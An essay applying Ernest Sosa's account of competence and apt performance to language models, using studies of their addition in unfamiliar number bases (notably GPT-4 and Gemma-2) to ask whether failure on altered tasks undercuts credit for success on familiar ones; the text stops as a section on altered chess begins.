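# Condition-relative competence in language models: what failure on altered tasks shows about success on familiar ones

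## Sosa's account of competence and when success earns credit

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text a user gives it. Language models have often done well at a familiar task and badly at a close variant of it. Addition is a simple example. In ordinary base-10 addition, a column that reaches ten carries a one to the column on its left. In base 9, it carries at nine and there is no digit 9, but the rest of the procedure is the same. So 25 + 47 is 72 in base 10 and 73 in base 9. A person who understands carrying can work out both, though the base-9 sum will take longer. Some language models have got nearly all two-digit sums right in base 10 but many wrong in base 9, even when the experimenters stated the base plainly.

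The model's base-10 answers are still correct, but its base-9 failures cast doubt on whether it deserves credit for them. A correct answer can come from an ability to add, from having seen the same sum before, or from luck. Ernest Sosa, a philosopher at Rutgers University, holds that a success earns credit when it manifests a competence, which he defines as a disposition to succeed when one tries, given that one is in suitable shape and in a suitable situation. This view is part of virtue epistemology, an approach Sosa pioneered that explains knowledge through the abilities of the person who knows.

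The last condition is the difficult one. Skidding on sheet ice doesn't count against a driver's ability, and a defender of the model could say the same about its failures in base 9. A critic could answer that adding in base 9 is still adding, so anyone who can't do it never learned to add. Sosa's account doesn't immediately settle this, but it lets both sides state exactly what they disagree about.

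### Accurate, adroit and apt

Sosa starts from attempts of any kind, and he summarized the idea in an interview with Marshall (2016), *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa*. He holds that success is better than failure, that a competent attempt is better, as an attempt, than an incompetent one, and that it is better to succeed through competence than through sheer luck. He calls an attempt "apt" if, and only if, its success manifests the agent's competence. These judgments don't depend on whether the attempt was worth making, so an assassin's shot can be apt and also a horrible murder.

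In *Knowing Full Well*, Sosa (2010) judges an archer's shot, his standing example, on three counts. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose an archer shoots skilfully, but a gust of wind pushes the arrow off course so that it would miss the target. Then another gust happens to push it back, and it hits the bull's-eye. The shot is not apt, because it hit the target by luck.

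In a footnote to *Knowing full well*, an earlier article version of the same chapter, Sosa (2008) adds a refinement. The shot with the two gusts does manifest the archer's competence in one respect, because the arrow left the bow at an angle, direction and speed that would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. But the arrow's hitting the bull's-eye does not manifest that competence. Finding some competence in the history of a success is therefore not enough to show that the success itself came from that competence.

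It also isn't enough for the competence to be one of the causes of the success. The archer's skill did help cause the hit, since the gusts would presumably have carried a badly released arrow somewhere else. In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), his fullest treatment of competence, Sosa writes that a success may derive from competence "deviantly, by luck", in which case it isn't apt (quoted in Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*).

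Sosa's account now depends heavily on the word "manifest", and some philosophers doubt that the idea is clear enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, Robert Roberts and Jay Wood complained that we lack an adequate understanding of what it is to believe something "because of" a virtue. This matters little for the archer, since anyone can see what the wind did, but it matters more for a language model, because the process behind its answer is mostly hidden and might only imitate a competence.

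Sosa's examples extend credit to inanimate objects, which counts against the objection that a computer program is the wrong kind of thing to receive it. In *Knowing Full Well* he says that a bridge performs well when it withstands a storm, and that we credit the bridge if it stood because it was strong and well made, but not if it stood only because the storm died down at the last minute. He treats a puppet with well-oiled hinges the same way. He reserves the word "agent" for something more, since people act for reasons that motivate them and a thermostat does not. But the credit a bridge can earn is enough to raise the question about base 9. If a model's correct sums result from how the model is built, they are to its credit in that sense, whether or not it is an agent.

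Credit also comes in degrees. Sosa asked Marshall to imagine a beginner whose hands an expert guides on the bow. The beginner may decide when to let go, which makes him responsible for the shot being taken but not necessarily for its hitting the target. He gets no credit for the arrow's accuracy if he affects neither where it points nor how far back the string goes, and a little credit if he affects them a little. Sosa uses the case to explain how a person can know something by taking another person's word for it, where most of the credit for getting it right belongs to the speaker. The case also applies to models, because users often include a good deal of help in their questions.

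### Seat, shape and situation

Buhr and colleagues quote Sosa's *Judgment and Agency*, which describes a competence in general as "a disposition to succeed with a certain aim". A thing can have a disposition without showing it. A wine glass is fragile while it sits in the cupboard, and an archer is still a good archer when she isn't shooting. Unlike fragility, a competence has a threshold. Someone who hits the target once in a thousand tries has some disposition to succeed, but nobody would call it a competence. The threshold can be far below certainty, so an archer who hits the bull's-eye half the time may well be competent.

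A disposition to succeed always has conditions, as Sosa has said from early on. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* traces the idea to a 1981 article, in which he required only that an intellectual virtue lead to the truth given the person's normal state and surroundings. By *Judgment and Agency*, this had become a three-part structure, which Sosa explains elsewhere with the example of a driver. A review of his textbook *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the full example.

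The innermost part is the seat, which for a driver lies in her brain, nervous system and body. It is what her lessons and her years on the road have left in her, and she keeps it while she is asleep or drunk. Next comes her shape: whether she is awake, sober and alert. Last comes her situation, which takes in the surface of the road, the lighting and whatever else outside her bears on how the drive goes. When all of these are in place together, she has the complete competence to drive well, there and then. (In some of his writings, the interview among them, Sosa says "skill" where he elsewhere says "seat".)

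Each of these can fail while the others hold. A driver who is asleep in bed still knows how to drive. If she is drunk, she still has what she learned but can't use it for the next few hours. If she is sober and wide awake on a road covered in ice, nothing about her has changed, only her situation. In each case she lacks the complete competence for as long as the problem lasts, but she keeps the competence she carries with her. To lose that, she would have to lose the seat, perhaps through a brain injury that wiped out what she had learned, and being awake, sober and on a dry road would not restore it.

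Losing the seat removes the competence itself, while bad shape or a bad situation only prevents its exercise. The boundary between seat and shape is somewhat vague. Buhr and colleagues point out that one could say a drunken archer has lost his skill for the evening. They think it better to say that he keeps it, because he only has to sober up to shoot well again, whereas acquiring the skill took long years of training. By this reasoning, a competence that can be restored with little effort was never really lost. This test is rough because it sets no threshold for how little effort is enough, but an experimenter can apply it to a machine.

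The word "competent" is also ambiguous. On a bad night, one person may say that our driver is competent to drive and another may deny it, and both may be right. In *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, Gómez Alonso (2021) explains that the first speaker means the innermost competence and the second means the complete one. He also warns against concluding that abilities come and go with the conditions. A glass wrapped in styrofoam still has the power to break, and the wrapping affects only whether it will exercise that power. This is an interpretation of Sosa, offered partly to keep readers from taking the three-part structure as a break with his earlier work. It seems the natural interpretation for the cases in later sections.

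A person can be competent without succeeding in all conditions. A competent driver need not cope with hurricanes, for example, and Sosa thinks that which conditions count depends largely on what a community cares about. But he told Marshall that an archer who made herself almost infallible by shooting only when the target was a foot away would have "an unimpressive competence". He did not say that it would be no competence, so a model that succeeds at base-10 sums could be credited broadly with a competence in addition, or narrowly with a competence only in base-10 addition. The narrow attribution is much safer, but the competence it credits may be about as unimpressive as the archer's.

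Sosa holds that coming close to failure makes no difference to whether a success is apt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with an archer who narrowly escaped being drugged before the competition, or whose shot a strong gust only just missed. She could easily have failed, but her shot is still apt. In *Telic Virtue Epistemology*, a later restatement, Sosa goes further with the huntress Diana, who overrates her chances and shoots in terrible shape and a terrible situation. Her hit is apt if her skill is still just competent enough in those conditions and the hit manifests it.

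On Sosa's account, a performer does not lose credit for succeeding in some conditions just because she would have failed in others. An archer who hits the target on a calm day loses no credit if she would have missed in a gale. So a model's failure in base 9 does not by itself take away credit for its correct answers in base 10. That failure counts against the credit only if it gives us reason to think that the base-10 answers never came from a competence in addition.

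### From archery to knowledge

Sosa developed this account to explain knowledge. He treats a belief as a performance that aims at truth. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the believer forms it competently, and apt if it is true because the believer formed it competently. Sosa holds that knowledge, at its basic level, is apt belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story from Linda Zagzebski that closely parallels the case of the two gusts. Mary looks into her living room, sees a man she takes to be her husband in his usual chair, and concludes that her husband is in the room. The man is actually his brother, whom she had no reason to think was in the country, but her husband happens to be dozing in another chair where she can't see him. Mary's belief is true and she formed it sensibly, but she doesn't know that her husband is there. The bad luck of seeing his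 brother was offset by the good luck of her husband being in the room. Philosophers have worked on such puzzles since Edmund Gettier showed that a true belief can be competent and still fall short of knowledge. On Sosa's account, Mary's belief is accurate and adroit but not apt.

*Knowledge, Reflection, and Action* (Sosa, 2015), an article that extends *Judgment and Agency*, also applies the three-part structure to answering a question. The parts are the person's skill in answering questions of that type, their present shape (whether they are awake, alert and sober), and their situation, such as whether the light is adequate and how far away the object is. Someone who can tell a barn from a shed by daylight still has that ability at midnight, but can't use it until morning.

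In a prominent thought experiment, a traveller looks at the only real barn in a district full of barn façades. Many philosophers deny that he knows it's a barn, since he would have been fooled almost anywhere else in the neighbourhood. Sosa disagrees. He told Marshall that if the traveller is alert, close by and in bright sunlight, his judgment is apt and he has what Sosa calls animal knowledge. The reasoning is the same as for the archer and the gale, because the façades elsewhere don't make his view of the real barn any worse. Philosophers who reject this verdict will probably also be readier to count a failure in base 9 against a success in base 10.

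Sosa places a reflective kind of knowledge above animal knowledge, and it requires that the believer also judge her own reliability well. He illustrates this with an archer who hunts. An archer in a competition must shoot when her turn comes, but a hunter can pass up a poor shot, and part of her competence is knowing when to do so. Similarly, before answering a question, a believer can ask whether her skill, shape and situation make a correct answer likely enough, and suspend judgment if they don't. A model that answers base-9 sums as readily as base-10 sums, but usually gets the base-9 sums wrong, seems to lack a competence of this higher kind. Most of the argument about altered tasks concerns the lower level, where the model's base-10 answers could still be apt.

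Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, and this report does not settle the question. Either way, a model's answer to a sum can be correct or incorrect, and it can come from a competence or from something else.

### How the account might apply to a language model

Applying Sosa's account to language models requires knowing roughly how a model answers a question. A model contains adjustable values called weights, often many billions of them. During training, the model predicts how pieces of text continue, bit by bit. After each prediction, a computer adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable. Developers usually follow this with further training that rewards helpful or correct answers. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed, no matter how many conversations people have with the model.

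The training distribution is the range of material that the model learned from, together with how often each kind of material occurs in it. Sums in base 10 are common in ordinary writing, such as receipts, textbooks and football scores. Sums in base 9 are far rarer and appear mostly in exercises on number bases.

The prompt is the text that a user gives the model. It may hold only a question, or it may also include worked examples, which are similar problems with their solutions written out. A few worked examples often improve a model's answers without any change to the weights. A user can also ask for step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and developers have trained many newer models to do this unasked. Whatever the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from. In a long addition, this lets the model write down a carried one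 and use it in the next column instead of having to produce the whole sum all at once. The reasoning budget is the amount of step-by-step reasoning that the developer or user allows.

Finally, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the sampling settings control how the software picks one. The best known setting is the temperature. Suppose the model gives the right digit a probability of 90 per cent and a single wrong digit the other 10. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the digits at those rates. At a temperature of 2, it takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. It then picks the wrong digit 25 per cent of the time, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

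With these terms in hand, here is a provisional way to line up the parts of a competence with the parts of a model:

| Part of the competence | Driver | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | What she has learned, in brain, nervous system and body | The learned weights |
| Shape | Awake, sober, alert | Reasoning budget and sampling settings |
| Situation | Road surface, lighting | The problem and its surroundings |

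The first row is the most secure. Weights last from one conversation to the next, training puts them in place at great expense, and they remain when nobody is using the model. Further training can alter or damage them, which would change the seat. A high temperature looks a lot like drunkenness. It impairs performance without changing anything the model learned, and one can undo it in a second. By the rough test that Buhr and colleagues applied to the drunken archer, it belongs to shape.

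The reasoning budget is a little harder to classify. Forbidding a model to write out any steps could count as putting it in poor shape or as putting it in an awkward situation, like that of a pupil who has to do a sum without paper. The table lists the budget under shape because it governs how the model works on any problem. This assumes that the agent is the whole running system. If the agent were the weights alone, both the budget and the sampling settings would be part of the situation.

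The prompt is harder to classify, since it could count as part of the model's shape or its situation. It comes from outside and contains the problem the model has to solve, which is a reason to count it as situation. But it also affects the internal activity that produces the answer. Two worked sums in base 9 may prepare a model much as a few practice shots prepare an archer, which is a reason to count the prompt as shape. The choice matters little as long as the weights stay the same, because the seat is unchanged either way.

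How much credit the model earns for a correct answer depends on how much of the task the prompt completes. A reminder that base 9 has no digit 9 still leaves the model to do the addition. A prompt that spells out every carry in the sum is closer to the expert's hands on the beginner's bow, so the model earns only partial credit, if any.

The table has no row for the training distribution because it is part of the history of the model's seat, as lessons are for a driver, and not part of the model's present condition. It also seems wrong to count a problem's resemblance to the training data as part of the model's situation. Base-9 addition would then be like an icy road, and failing at it would not count against the model's competence. But ice is a condition the driver meets while driving, whereas carrying at the right number seems to be part of adding itself.

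The table at least suggests what to try when a model fails in base 9. An experimenter can leave the weights alone and improve everything else by lowering the temperature, allowing more steps, restating the rule, and adding a worked example. If the sums then come out right, there is some reason to think that the model had the seat all along and that the original conditions kept it from using it. This reason is weaker if the worked example taught the model how to do the sums. If the sums still come out wrong, the model is like a driver who can't make a turn even when sober and awake on a dry road in daylight.

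## Addition in base 9 and base 8

The sum 27 + 62 needs no carrying in base 10. Seven and two make nine, two and six make eight, and the answer is 89. In base 9, nine is written as 10, so adding seven and two gives 0 in the ones column and a carried 1. Two, six and the carried 1 also make nine, which gives another 0 and another carried 1, so the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 is two nines and seven ones, or twenty-five, and 62 is six nines and two ones, or fifty-six. Their sum is eighty-one, or nine nines, which is written as 100 in base 9. Someone who forgot the base and answered 89 would not have written a valid base-9 number, because base 9 has no digit 9.

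Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) open *Reasoning or Reciting?* with this sum. They wanted to know how much of a model's success comes from general reasoning skill, and how much from recognising tasks that were common in its training. They tested four models from 2023: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and PaLM-2 from Google. All four are long out of date, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

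### One condition changed

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function f_w(x) = y, where x is the input, y is the correct output and w is the set of conditions, which they call a world. If f is addition and x is 27 + 62, then y is 89 when w is base 10 and 100 when w is base 9. Their test varies w, while most tests keep w fixed and vary x, which measures whether a model can do new sums of the same kind.

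The researchers call the usual conditions the default world and the altered ones counterfactual. The term "counterfactual" is a little misleading, because models may have encountered the altered conditions before. These conditions only have to be much rarer than the usual ones, as base 9 is compared with base 10. The researchers built 11 pairs of tasks this way, including one about chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

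Each arithmetic prompt named the base, listed its digits and gave a two-digit addition problem. The researchers set the temperature to 0 so that the model would always choose the most probable next token. They ran every test twice, once with the sentence "Let's think step by step" in the prompt and once without.

Wu and colleagues reason that a model that has learned a general procedure for addition, with the base as one of its settings, should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while a model whose procedure works only in base 10 should do worse. This assumes that the two versions are about equally hard, which they admit they can't always guarantee. Base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 has an extra digit symbol to keep track of. These differences could account for part of a gap in performance, though it's hard to believe that they could turn a perfect score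 into a failing one.

A model might also fail because it ignored the instruction about the base, which would tell us little about its ability to add. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question meant to test whether the model had understood the changed base. They asked which number follows a given one, using 100 numbers that end in the highest digit and 100 that end in 0 for each base. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, but a model still counting in base 10 would answer 19. The number after 20 is 21 in both bases. A model that ignored the instruction completely would therefore get half the questions right, so a score near 50 per cent does not show comprehension.

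### GPT-4's scores

GPT-4 did 1,000 sums in each base. The table gives the accuracy Wu and colleagues report, in per cent. The last column comes from a separate experiment with worked examples.

| Base | Sums, no request for steps | Sums, steps requested | Comprehension check | Sums, steps requested, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
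| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 91.0 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 | 88.7 |

The fall from 100.0 per cent in base 10 to 23.4 in base 9 is large, and there is a tempting explanation for the second figure. Some base-9 sums involve no carrying, and for those the base makes no difference: 25 + 41 is 66 either way. It is easy to work out how common they are. The right-hand digits run from 0 to 8, which gives 81 possible pairs, and 45 of these add up to 8 or less. The left-hand digit of a two-digit number can't be 0, which leaves 64 pairs, and 28 of these add up to 8 or less. The share of sums with no carrying is therefore

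28/64 × 45/81 ≈ 0.243,

or about 24 per cent. A model that ignored the instruction and simply added in base 10 would get these sums right and all the others wrong. On a random sample, its score would look almost exactly like GPT-4's.

This explanation is wrong. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues state that outside base 10 they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. Every base-9 sum in the test therefore involved a carry, and a model that only added in base 10 would have scored 0. GPT-4's 234 correct answers must have come from a process that took the base into account. It would probably have scored higher on a random sample, which would also have included the easier sums that have the same answer in both bases. If it had got all of those right, its accuracy would have been about 42 per cent when not asked to work in steps and about 54 per cent when asked.

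GPT-4's score of 90 per cent on the comprehension check is also good evidence that it knew what base 9 was. It made 20 mistakes on 200 questions, so even if all of them were on the 100 numbers ending in 8, it still moved on to the next column correctly at least 80 times. But this doesn't show that it kept using base 9 while adding. The prompt for the check told the model to count through the few preceding numbers first, and the sums didn't include that step. Someone could also know that 20 follows 18 in base 9 without knowing that 7 + 5 is 13. The check rules out the explanation that GPT-4 failed because it didn't understand the instruction, but leaves other explanations open.

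Two of the other models may well have failed because they did not register the change of base. On the base-9 check, Claude scored 47.5 per cent and PaLM-2 scored 53.5 per cent, about what a model would get by counting in base 10. On the base-9 sums, without a request for steps, they scored 0.2 and 2.2 per cent, as one would expect if both had kept adding in base 10. Their scores on the sums are therefore weak evidence of how well they can add in base 9. GPT-3.5 falls in between, with 77.0 per cent on the check and 6.6 per cent on the sums.

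Wu and colleagues accept that a low score on the check makes the conclusion less certain. They reply that the gaps are often too large to leave much doubt, and that passing the check in base 10 while failing it in base 9 is itself a sign that a model is overfitted to the usual conditions. That seems right about the models in general, but it is weaker as a claim about their addition, because the answers of a model that never switches to base 9 don't show how well it can add in base 9.

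GPT-4 was less accurate on longer sums in every base. When asked for steps, it got 83.4 per cent of four-digit sums right in base 10 and 14.6 per cent in base 9. So its competence in base 10 also depended on the length of the sum, and its success on short sums did not show that it could add numbers of any size.

In base 8, asking GPT-4 for steps lowered its accuracy from 82.3 to 60.2 per cent. This is odd, because the earlier comparison of a model with a driver listed the reasoning budget under shape, and more reasoning should put a model in better shape. Wu and colleagues offer two possible reasons for similar drops elsewhere in their results. A request for steps may lead a model to treat an easy task as harder than it is. Or the model may have memorised answers without learning how to derive them, and so make mistakes when it has to spell out a derivation.

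If GPT-4 had memorised its base-8 answers, they would not come from competence in addition, and it would deserve little credit for them. But people can also do some things fluently yet stumble when they have to describe each step, and we don't usually conclude that they never had the skill.

### Why bases 8 and 16 went better

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, so closeness to base 10 doesn't explain which bases were easier. Without instructions to work step by step, the other three models showed the same pattern with much lower accuracy. PaLM-2, for example, got 23.4 per cent of sums right in base 16 and only 2.2 per cent in base 9.

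Wu and colleagues attribute this to how common the bases are. Programmers use base 16 for colours and memory addresses, and base 8 for file permissions, so a model's training text is likely to contain a good deal of both. Hardly anyone uses base 9 or base 11. The researchers infer these frequencies from general knowledge, and they concede that nobody can be certain how rare a given condition is in a model's training data. Base 16 also had a small advantage in their test, because their rule for choosing sums allowed some that need no carrying, such as 25 + 47 = 6C (C is the digit for twelve). Every sum in bases 8 and 9 involved a carry, so the comparison between those two is fairer, and it shows a wide gap.

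The gap between base 8 and base 9 is evidence against GPT-4 having a single procedure for adding, with the base as a setting, because there is no obvious reason such a procedure would work so much better in base 8. But the gap is not enough to conclude that GPT-4 was only recalling sums it had seen. Practice makes people better too, and a programmer who works with base 16 every day will add in it faster and more accurately than a mathematician who never does.

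But column addition requires a table of single-digit sums as well as a procedure, and the table changes with the base. Seven and five make 12 in base 10, 13 in base 9 and 14 in base 8. Most adults know the base-10 table by heart but would have to work out the base-9 table as they went. GPT-4 may have known how to carry but lacked reliable entries for the unusual tables. If so, it had much of what we mean by being able to add, and had learned more of the table for base 8 than for base 9. We can't tell from accuracy scores alone whether this is so, but the worked examples give a hint.

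### What the worked examples added

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues put up to 16 solved sums before the question, all in the same base as the question. Each solution explained the steps in words. For 25 + 68 in base 11, for example, 5 + 8 is 12, so the 2 is written down and the 1 is carried. Then 2 + 6 is 8, and adding the carried 1 makes 9, so the answer is 92.

With 16 examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. Sosa allows that an archer can be competent while missing fairly often, so a model with the higher score would meet any reasonable threshold for competence in base-9 addition, at least with the examples in place. Whether 38.6 per cent is enough is less clear, since that rate would be good for an archer hitting bull's-eyes but terrible for a cashier adding prices. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained. Progress had slowed by the sixteenth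 example, and they think more examples are unlikely to close the gap entirely.

The rise can be read in two ways. GPT-4 may have been able to add in base 9 all along but needed the examples in order to do so, just as someone who can tell a barn from a shed needs daylight to do it. Or it may have been unable to add in base 9 until the examples taught it how. Only the first reading is compatible with the broad attribution, which credits GPT-4 with competence in addition and not just in base-10 addition.

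The base-8 results fit the first reading well. A single worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.2 to 97.3 per cent. One example contains two columns of digits, so it can hardly have taught the model the base-8 addition table. GPT-4 must already have had nearly everything it needed, and the example presumably showed it how to set out the work. Under the rough test from the previous section, a competence was never really lost if one can restore it with little effort. By that test, GPT-4 could add in base 8.

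In base 9, by contrast, accuracy climbed gradually, from 48.1 per cent with one example to 67.0 with two, 79.7 with four and 85.8 with eight. This is roughly what one would expect if the model lacked an addition table for base 9 and was collecting entries from the examples. Base 9 has only 45 different single-digit sums, counting 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 as one, and 20 of them involve a carry. Sixteen examples contain 32 columns, enough to cover a good part of the table. With more examples, GPT-4 may have got some answers right by looking up the sums in the prompt.

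Giving GPT-4 one example lowered its accuracy from 56.5 to 25.7 per cent in base 11 and from 74.0 to 49.1 per cent in base 16, before accuracy recovered with further examples. Neither reading predicts this drop. Perhaps GPT-4 already had a method that worked fairly well, such as converting to base 10 and back, and the example led it to copy a column-by-column method without knowing the addition table for that base. This is a guess, but it would fit with the recovery, since further examples supply more of the table's entries.

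The 16 examples may have taught GPT-4 something even though its weights stayed the same and the effect vanished with the conversation. GPT-4 used the examples with abilities it already had, but what it had may have been an ability to learn a new system from examples, not an ability to add in base 9. A student who can learn to add in base 9 in ten minutes has a valuable competence, but still can't do it before the lesson.

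An experimenter could test the two readings by choosing worked examples that share no columns with the question, or by giving examples in base 8 and questions in base 9. If accuracy still rose, the examples would have conveyed something about method or format, and the addition table must have come from the model.

Unfamiliar digits provide a purer case of a missing condition. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) describes tests in which models did ordinary base-10 arithmetic with numerals from other scripts, while the rest of the prompt stayed in English. Several changes to the prompt helped, most of all an explicit list matching each foreign digit to a familiar one. Addition works the same way in any script, so the list can't have taught the models to add and only let them use an ability they already had.

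Stating a rule isn't always enough, though. *KhatianDoc* (2026) reports a test that gave models symbols from Bengali land records as text, along with a base-16 rule for converting them into decimals. The models' answers were off by between 0.40 and 0.42 on average, while always guessing the average value would have given an average error of only 0.237. *KhatianDoc* concludes that the models lacked even partial competence at this kind of arithmetic. This is weak evidence about addition, since the task is conversion and the unfamiliar symbols may have caused as much trouble as the base.

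### Inside a failed sum in base 8

Accuracy scores also don't show whether a model adds badly or adds well in the wrong base. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, looked inside a model and found signs of the latter. They worked mainly with Gemma-2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion weights, small enough to study in detail.

They began with an invented task they call off-by-one addition. The prompt contains examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by the problem 3 + 3. A model that uses ordinary arithmetic will answer 6, and one that follows the pattern will answer 7. All six models they tried picked up the pattern to some extent, and did better with more examples.

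Gemma processes text in 42 layers, each with 16 attention heads, for a total of 672. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier points in the text to later ones. To find the heads that add the extra 1, Ye and colleagues ran the model on two prompts, one with ordinary sums as examples and one with off-by-one sums. They then replaced a head's output in the off-by-one run with its output from the ordinary run. If this pushed the answer from 7 back towards 6, the head had been helping to add the 1.

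They found three groups of heads that seem to work together. One group detects, at each example's answer, that the number differs from the ordinary sum. A second group, which they call function induction heads, carries this discrepancy to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its own answer. A third group, in the last two layers, appears to weigh the ordinary answer against the adjusted one.

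Each of the six main function induction heads does a different part of the job. One makes the number just above the ordinary sum more probable, for example, while another does the same for all the larger digits. When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of these six heads with their output from the ordinary run, Gemma's accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86 per cent to 0. Its accuracy on ordinary addition, given the same prompts, rose to 100 per cent. Replacing six heads chosen at random had little effect.

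So Gemma seems to work out the ordinary sum and then add 1. Ye and colleagues also checked which answer the model favoured at each layer, and found that the ordinary and off-by-one runs began to differ clearly only after layer 25.

Ye and colleagues then tried base-8 addition. Each prompt contained 32 solved sums, such as 25 + 16 = 43, followed by one to complete. The examples were bare equations, so the model had to infer the base from them. The same six heads also played a part here, which is surprising because base-8 addition doesn't look like adding a constant. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model may begin with the base-10 sum and then adjust it, and they describe a three-case method of doing this for two-digit sums.

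If the right-hand digits add up to 7 or less, the base-10 answer needs no adjustment, so 60 + 16 is 76 in both bases. If they add up to 8 or 9, only base 8 carries, and both digits of the answer change. The sum 13 + 35 is 48 in base 10, but in base 8 the 3 and 5 leave 0 and carry 1, which gives 50. If the right-hand digits add up to 10 or more, both bases carry, and the left-hand digit is already correct. The right-hand digit goes up by 2, because carrying removes eight from the column in base 8 and ten in base 10. For example, 25 + 16 is 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8.

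Ye and colleagues tested Gemma on 100 prompts of each kind:

| Right-hand digits add up to | Example | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Gemma left the base-10 sum as it was | Gemma did what base 8 requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 68 | 16 |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 83 | 14 |

When the digits added up to 8 or 9, Gemma failed to adjust the sum properly in 84 per cent of cases. It gave the plain base-10 sum 68 times, and 16 times it changed only the left-hand digit, which is like answering 58 to 13 + 35. When the digits added up to 10 or more, it made no adjustment in 83 per cent of cases. It also changed 7 per cent of the sums that needed no adjustment. When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of the six heads, as before, Gemma gave the plain base-10 sum in all 300 cases.

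Most of Gemma's wrong answers in base 8 were thus correct answers in base 10. Gemma was applying a competence very reliably, but it was the wrong one for the task. If a driver heading for a new address takes her usual exit to the office by mistake, nobody concludes that her earlier trips to the office were luck. Gemma's failures in base 8 give us no more reason to doubt that it deserves credit for its correct sums in base 10. If anything, they are further evidence that it can add in base 10, even when the prompt specifies a different base.

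Gemma's errors count against crediting it with addition in general, because it didn't adjust the sum when it should have. Going through base 10 isn't itself a problem, since plenty of people would do the same and the three-case method always gives the right answer if followed. Ye and colleagues think that Gemma could learn a simple operation from the examples, such as adding 2, but not when to apply it.

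Gemma's 93 correct answers in the easy cases may not show that it can add in base 8. If it got 76 for 60 + 16 by adding in base 10 without changing the result, then the answer is right in base 8 only because the sum is the same in both bases. The answer would manifest a competence in base 10 addition, but its correctness in base 8 would be luck, rather like the shot with the two gusts, which left the bow skilfully and still hit the target by luck. Ye and colleagues warn that accuracy scores can hide a flawed process in this way. Wu and colleagues kept such cases from inflating their scores by leaving out all sums with the same answer in both bases.

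Ye and colleagues showed that the model computes the ordinary sum first in off-by-one addition, but they only propose this as a possible explanation for base 8. Gemma was not told the base, had no chance to write out steps, and was much less capable than GPT-4, so its errors may differ from those GPT-4 made in base 9.

The experiment also does not show how Gemma arrives at the base-10 sum. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) cites findings that models often represent numbers by their remainders on division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. The remainder on division by 10 is the last digit in base 10, so a model that does this has base 10 built into its representation of numbers. The last digit in base 9 is the remainder on division by 9, which such a model would have to get in some other way. The paper also cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found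 that models do arithmetic with a large collection of rules of thumb rather than a general algorithm.

The paper adds a small experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, after training it on plain arithmetic. A simple statistical tool could read the last digits of the two numbers from the model's internal activity just before it answered, but could barely detect the last digit of their sum. The paper concludes that training can produce locally useful structure without anything like a rule for addition that extends beyond the training range. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the model is tiny and such a tool can miss information stored in a more complicated form. But it makes the narrow attribution look like a natural description of how some models add, and not just a more cautious version of the broad one.

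### Newer models

Arithmetic in unusual bases remains a popular test. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), for example, pairs base-10 sums with sums in bases such as 8, 9, 11 and 16. The main change since 2023 has been the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight such models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. They gave each model 32 attempts at every problem to measure how much repeated attempts add to first-attempt accuracy. They found that models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once.

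The first attempt matters more when deciding whether to credit a model with a competence, because a model that gets a sum right only once in 32 attempts is well below the threshold. The eight models have between 1.5 and 120 billion weights and don't include the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4's failures in 2023 are no reason to expect those stronger models to fail in the same way.

Individual answers can be more informative than total scores. Suppose a model is asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, where the correct answer is 146. If it answers 116, it has given the base-10 sum, as Gemma often did in base 8.

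*Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) reports a different kind of mistake. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was given 411 + 421200 in base 5 and answered 422211 instead of 422111. It correctly carried at five but got one digit wrong, whereas adding in base 10 would have given 421611. A test that records only right and wrong answers would count this the same as answering 116 in base 7. But someone who can add in base 5 makes a slip like this now and then, while the answer 116 comes from not adding in base 7 at all.

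## Chess with swapped pieces and scrambled boards

Base-9 addition needs its own table of single-digit sums, so a model may fail at it only because it never learned that table. An experimenter can make a much smaller change to a chess task. Each piece moves the same way wherever it stands, so someone who knows the rules can find the legal moves on a board nobody has seen before. A computer can check whether a move is legal and estimate how good it is.

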